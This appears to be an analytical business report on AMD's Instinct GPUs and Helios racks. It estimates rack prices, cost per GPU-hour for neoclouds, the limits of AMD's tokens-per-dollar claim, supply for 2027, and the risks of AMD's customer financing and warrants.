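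Hyde leads competitive intelligence at Dell, and he is criticizing a competing product, Supermicro and VAST Data's CNode-X, which uses Nvidia's GPUs. He isn't objecting to AMD, whose GPUs Dell also sells. ServeTheHome's *The AMD Instinct MI350P is a HBM PCIe AI Accelerator* shows eight MI350P cards in a Dell PowerEdge server. Dell doesn't write ROCm or make the GPU either, so it would have to take some faults to AMD. Dell offers one telephone number and a contract, which an integrator, HPE or Supermicro could offer too.

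The objection is still a good one. Shan and colleagues, who don't sell servers, make a similar point about Helios, where AMD has to work with Broadcom to solve problems in the rack's internal network. TBR says AMD has yet to prove that support will be consistent across partners. Nvidia makes its own switches and network cards as well as its GPUs, so there are fewer companies to argue over who is responsible for a fault, although customers still buy the finished machines from firms such as Dell.

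The engineers' time and the missing application could easily cost more than the idle hardware. At AMD's estimated price, an eight-card MI350P server written off over four years costs about $224 a day, so a week's dispute wastes less than $1,600 of equipment. Hyde's own questions about whom the customer calls and whether the vendors have a joint support agreement are worth asking every supplier, including Dell. A buyer could also ask for one list of software versions that all the suppliers have tested together, and for a named company that must keep working on a fault until someone fixes it.

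### Enterprises already using AMD for AI

AT&T, the US telephone company, is the clearest enterprise example from the July conference. It uses AMD technology for AI in the cloud, on its own premises and on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. It also used Instinct GPUs and ROCm for OTel 2.0, an open-source telecoms model developed with AMD and Microsoft. Burke reports that the model should help operators interpret network data, understand technical standards and find faults faster. AMD calls it the largest and best-performing model of its kind, but the launch release doesn't say how many GPUs AT&T uses, what they cost or whether they replaced Nvidia's.

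AT&T is an unusual enterprise, with a large engineering staff and decades of experience running networks. Its example shows that a big company can do serious work on ROCm, but a regional hospital would find moving to ROCm harder.

Other customers use AMD's CPUs for AI, which requires no change from CUDA. In its statement for AMD's conference, the database company Aerospike described fraud detection on Google Cloud servers with EPYC chips. Cisco's work with AMD is more a joint product than a deployment. It combines Cisco's networking and security software with AMD systems, including small desk-side computers that run models locally.

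Andani expects most enterprises to mix these approaches, running open models on their own servers and calling a frontier model in the cloud for work that needs one. An insurer could sort and summarise claims on a single MI350P server, keeping the documents on site, and send only the hardest questions to the cloud, with customers' names removed. It could put the server in a rack it already has and measure the cost per claim before buying a second.

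## What Helios changes for neoclouds

A neocloud borrows money to buy GPUs, rents them out, and has to repay the loan before newer chips make the old ones hard to rent. Helios makes the minimum investment much larger. Crusoe planned to pay about $31,000 per MI355X GPU, and at that price a small cloud could start with one eight-GPU server for about $250,000. The smallest Helios purchase is a rack of 72 GPUs, which costs an estimated $5 million or more and needs a room with liquid cooling and 245 kilowatts of available power.

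### Renting by the hour or selling tokens

The loan usually covers only part of the purchase (70% in CoreWeave's August deal), and shareholders supply the rest. The neocloud then has two main ways to earn the money back.

The first is to rent out GPUs by the hour. The customer chooses the model and the software, and pays the same whether the GPU is working or waiting for data. Customers who sign for several years expect a lower price than those who need a cluster for a week, but they spare the neocloud the risk of unrented machines.

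A company can also run the models itself and charge for tokens, as Fireworks AI does. If a software update makes its GPUs 20% faster, its cost per token falls by a sixth, and it keeps the saving until competitors cut their prices. If it rents the GPUs by the hour instead, the customer gets that gain. But a company that sells tokens earns nothing from a GPU when nobody is sending requests.

The hardware loses value quickly, partly because AMD keeps improving it. AMD plans to launch the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028, each with its own Helios rack. If a neocloud installs today's version in early 2027 with a four-year loan, two newer generations would be out halfway through the loan. If rental prices fell by 20% a year, the average price over the four years would be 74% of the starting price. The neocloud would therefore have to set its starting price about 35% above its average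 cost to break even.

AMD's own marketing figures show how badly this can hurt owners of older chips. AMD claims that an MI455X produces 34 times as many tokens as an MI355X, based on measurements and calculations with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. At the estimated rack price, an MI455X costs about 2.4 times as much as Crusoe's MI355X. If AMD's claim held, a dollar spent on the new chip would produce about 14 times as many tokens as a dollar spent on the old one, and few customers would rent an MI355X for that model at anything near its present price. The gap must be much smaller for most work, since the new chip's peak four-bit speed is only about four times as high. The rest of the 34-fold gain presumably comes from linking 72 GPUs, from better software and from the response speeds AMD chose to test.

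### Is $5 million the real price?

AMD hasn't published a price for Helios. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, put it at $5 million to $5.5 million per rack. Digital Citizen's *AMD Helios AI Racks Could Cost Up to $5.5 Million* gives the same range, citing only "an industry estimate", while a news summary, *AMD Helios Rack System Challenges Nvidia With Microsoft Deployment* (2026), cites CNBC. The three articles probably repeat a single estimate, so they don't confirm one another. An earlier TechRadar headline, *A secret AMD Christmas tree?*, called Helios a $3 million rack after the Open Compute Project's 2025 summit.

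The cost of the memory makes the higher figure believable. Even at the previous generation's price of about $50 per gigabyte, the 31 terabytes of HBM in a rack would cost about $1.6 million, and The Next Web reports that HBM prices have risen sharply. Neoclouds can borrow, and TensorWave has already signed a contract that could require more than a thousand racks, although The Next Web concluded that only hyperscalers and governments could afford that much memory.

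Large buyers may pay much less. Morgan (2026), in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, expected Microsoft to spend $5 billion to $10 billion on hundreds of thousands of GPUs in Helios racks. Even 200,000 GPUs for $10 billion would cost $50,000 each, or $3.6 million per rack. Morgan was guessing too, since neither company had disclosed the order's size, but a discount that large would not be surprising for a customer like Microsoft. A neocloud ordering 20 racks has much less bargaining power.

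In November AMD announced the MI450X, a GPU with less memory, as another option for Helios (Peddie, 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*). It should be cheaper to make, but a cloud that chose it would give up some of the memory that is AMD's clearest advantage over Nvidia.

### The cost of one GPU for one hour

At $5.25 million, the middle of the estimated range, the purchase price works out as follows:

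- $5,250,000 ÷ 72 GPUs = $72,917 per GPU
- 4 years × 8,760 hours = 35,040 hours
- $72,917 ÷ 35,040 = $2.08 per GPU-hour

This assumes customers pay for every GPU-hour over the four years. If they pay for only 60% of them, each paid GPU-hour has to bring in $3.47 to cover the cost of the rack.

Rent, interest and electricity could add about $1.34 per GPU-hour. TensorWave's abandoned Texas lease would have cost about $1.95 million a year per megawatt, or 76 cents per GPU-hour for a Helios rack. Interest would add 31 cents if a neocloud borrowed the rack's full price at 7% and repaid it monthly over four years. CoreWeave pays about that rate on a loan secured by its contract with Meta. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 27 cents if the rent doesn't include it.

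| Cost per GPU-hour sold | All hours sold | 80% sold | 60% sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | $2.08 | $2.60 | $3.47 |
| Building | $0.76 | $0.95 | $1.26 |
| Interest | $0.31 | $0.39 | $0.52 |
| Electricity | $0.27 | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| Total | $3.42 | $4.21 | $5.52 |

The totals leave out storage, networking between racks, cooling power, repairs and staff, so the real costs are higher. At 60% utilisation, the neocloud has to charge 61% more per hour than if it sold every hour. This is why a long contract with one large customer is attractive, even at a low price. A longer contract also spreads the purchase price over more hours. Over the six years of TensorWave's agreement with OpenAI, the rack would cost $1.39 per GPU-hour instead of $2.08.

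A neocloud that buys AMD hardware may find it harder to rent out its machines than one that buys Nvidia's. According to the summary that credits CNBC, AMD has 4.5% of the data centre GPU market and Nvidia 95%, so most potential customers have software written for Nvidia.

These costs are hard to compare with what customers pay for Helios, because TensorWave and OpenAI haven't disclosed the price in their contract and AMD hasn't published the hourly prices behind its sales claims. As a rough guide, the older MI355X costs 88 cents per hour at Crusoe's price, on the same four-year basis. A cloud would have to charge about 2.4 times its MI355X price for an MI455X to recover the purchase equally fast. At $3 per GPU-hour, a cloud offering Helios would lose money over four years even with no idle time, unless it had paid less for the rack or the building than assumed here.

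### "Up to 30% more tokens per dollar"

AMD's headline claim for Helios is up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. According to a footnote to its launch release, AMD calculated this by dividing its estimate of each rack's token output by its projection of what each rack's GPUs would rent for.

The estimate covers one model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output per request. AMD combined results at low, medium and high response speeds. Requests this long need a lot of memory for the KV cache, so they favour the rack with more HBM. A cloud whose customers send short requests might see a smaller advantage.

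The hourly prices matter even more. If both racks rented for the same amount, Helios would need to produce 30% more tokens to justify AMD's claim. That is conceivable, given its 50% larger memory. But Digital Citizen puts the price of Nvidia's rack at $3.5 million to $4 million, which makes Helios about 40% more expensive. If rents rose in proportion, Helios would need to produce 82% more tokens. Adding the same building and electricity costs to both racks, and interest at the same rate, lowers the requirement to about 62%. That still looks too high for a rack whose dense computing power is 15% greater and whose memory is 50% larger.

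AMD must therefore have assumed that Helios would rent for much less than its estimated purchase price implies, or that the two racks cost about the same. In the first case, customers would get more tokens per dollar because the neocloud bought the more expensive rack and rented it out cheaply, but the difference would come out of the neocloud's profit. A neocloud would need AMD to repeat the comparison using purchase price, power and financing instead of rent.

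Nvidia's October revision lowered Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth by 11%, which may have helped AMD's case. If AMD's July estimate used the old figure, it may have overstated how many tokens Nvidia's rack can produce.

Measurements would settle more than this arithmetic. ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026) reported in mid-November that AMD had released inference results for MI455X GPUs running in Helios. AMD ran those tests itself, and no independent tester appears to have published results for Helios by early December. The laboratories that have the racks could publish their own results, but they also buy from Nvidia and have little reason to show either supplier how satisfied they are.

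### From "full production" to working racks

AMD said on 23 July that Helios was in full production, but no customer had yet received a regular shipment. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that shipping would start by the end of the third quarter, and Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026) expected a broader increase in the fourth. In its August results, AMD (2026) quoted Lisa Su as saying that Helios was beginning to ramp up.

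AMD seems to have kept to this schedule. On 3 November, Su told financial analysts that the company had shipped MI455X GPUs in volume during the third quarter. She said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She called the performance very strong, but Kovar reports no figures for it.

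A rack that is "online" may not be serving users yet, since a laboratory may first run its real models on it for weeks to find faults. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026), citing Reuters, described Meta as testing early systems, an earlier stage than Su's account suggests. It is also unclear how many racks each customer has.

AMD's forecast gives a rough idea of the pace of Helios deliveries. The company expected revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, $3.6 billion more than in the third. If the whole increase came from Helios at the estimated price, AMD would deliver about 690 more racks than in the third quarter, and those racks would use 170 megawatts. The true number could be well below that because AMD also expected to sell more Venice CPUs, or higher because AMD doesn't receive the full price of a rack that another company builds.

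None of the five customers with working racks is a neocloud. Smaller clouds are more likely to buy from HPE, Dell, Lenovo or Supermicro, and Su expected those companies to begin shipping Helios in the fourth quarter. For smaller clouds, ABI Research's date for mass production, the second quarter of 2027, may be a better guide than AMD's July announcement. The first capacity TensorWave has given a date for is due in the first half of 2027, which fits ABI's date.

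### What is left for smaller clouds

Morgan wrote in July that AMD and Nvidia had already sold every GPU and CPU they could make for the rest of 2026. A neocloud without an order by then was competing for 2027 supply.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have together committed to about 14 gigawatts. OpenAI accounts for 6 and Anthropic for up to 2, which leaves about 6 for Meta. The orders are spread over several years, but the three companies will take a lot of Helios racks soon. OpenAI planned to speed up its deployments throughout 2027, and deployment of Anthropic's first gigawatt is due to start that year.

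At the November results call, an analyst asked Su about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. That would be about 12,000 racks, worth $63 billion at an estimated $5.25 million each. If OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each took 900 megawatts, about 1,200 racks would be left for everyone else. At the same price per rack, Morgan's estimate of Microsoft's order comes to between 950 and 1,900 racks. Oracle and HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, would also want some.

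Vultr and Cirrascale, two smaller clouds that AMD names as Helios customers, would come after these buyers if AMD allocated racks by order size. AMD's release doesn't give the size of their orders or a delivery date. Su told the analysts that AMD had planned 2027 jointly with its customers and that "we know where the GPUs are going", down to the data centre. This reassures investors, but a cloud that hasn't reserved racks has to hope that AMD can increase production, which Su said it was working on, or that a larger customer's data centre is finished late.

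Even a tiny share could transform a small company. One percent of 3 gigawatts is about 120 racks, or 8,600 GPUs, which would nearly match the power of TensorWave's whole installed fleet and cost about $630 million.

AMD has good reasons to set some racks aside for small clouds. It lists the loss of a significant customer among the risks to its business, and that risk grows when a few laboratories buy most of its output. Small clouds probably also pay closer to the full price. They let developers try Helios for a few hours, which helps ROCm more than another private cluster at OpenAI would.

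### When the chip maker helps pay

A neocloud that gets an allocation still has to pay for it, and AMD sometimes helps, most simply by guaranteeing a loan, as it reportedly did for Crusoe. In the example above, interest would cost 70 cents per GPU-hour at 15%, the top of the range for loans CoreWeave guarantees itself, and 26 cents at the 6% Crusoe reportedly got. That saves the neocloud about $1.1 million per rack over four years. AMD pays nothing under the guarantee unless the neocloud runs into trouble.

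AMD also buys shares in its customers, as it did with TensorWave. The resulting orders can be worth far more than AMD's investment. If lenders cover 70% of a GPU purchase, $30 million from shareholders can support $100 million of GPUs.

The largest customers get warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price. OpenAI's could be worth $96 billion if AMD delivers all 6 gigawatts and its share price reaches $600. Six gigawatts is about 24,000 racks, which would cost $126 billion at today's estimated price, though later generations will be priced differently. If both conditions were met, the shares would cover about three-quarters of the hardware bill, at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, whose stakes would shrink. A small cloud that pays cash for the same rack gets far worse terms.

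Warrants already have a visible effect on AMD's accounts. The estimated value of what AMD owes customers in warrants changed by $1.097 billion in the third quarter, equal to 45% of the quarter's net income, according to Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026). Blackwood warns that this makes AMD's profits harder to compare with its operating results. Warrant accounting and limited supply were main topics of the results call, according to 东方财富网's *AMD算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

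Critics call such deals circular because some of the money returns to the company that supplied it. For example, AMD owns part of TensorWave, which will buy AMD's GPUs and rent them to OpenAI. If those GPUs count towards the 6 gigawatts, their delivery will also help OpenAI earn AMD shares. AMD can report the GPU sale even if OpenAI's customers never pay enough to cover the cost.

The greater danger is that a fall in demand for AI computing could hurt AMD in several ways at once. AMD would sell fewer chips, its stakes in neoclouds would lose value, and lenders and landlords would call on its guarantees. Makers of telephone equipment such as Lucent and Nortel went through something similar around 2000, when new network companies they had lent money to failed.

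The usual defence of such financing is that manufacturers of expensive equipment have long offered it, and that customers who borrow to buy equipment can still need it. Under the OpenAI warrants, AMD gives up shares only after it has shipped the hardware. When asked whether customers would have the money and land for their 2027 plans, Su said AMD had good visibility into their sites and power supplies, which addresses the question of land better than that of money.

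AMD could absorb the losses if its known guarantees to neoclouds were called in. Crusoe's $300 million loan is about 3.5% of the $8.5 billion in data centre revenue AMD reported for the third quarter. But AMD also agreed to support the first phase of TensorWave's $6.5 billion Texas lease, before that deal collapsed. A few guarantees on that scale would be a serious burden, and they would come due when AMD could least afford to pay them.
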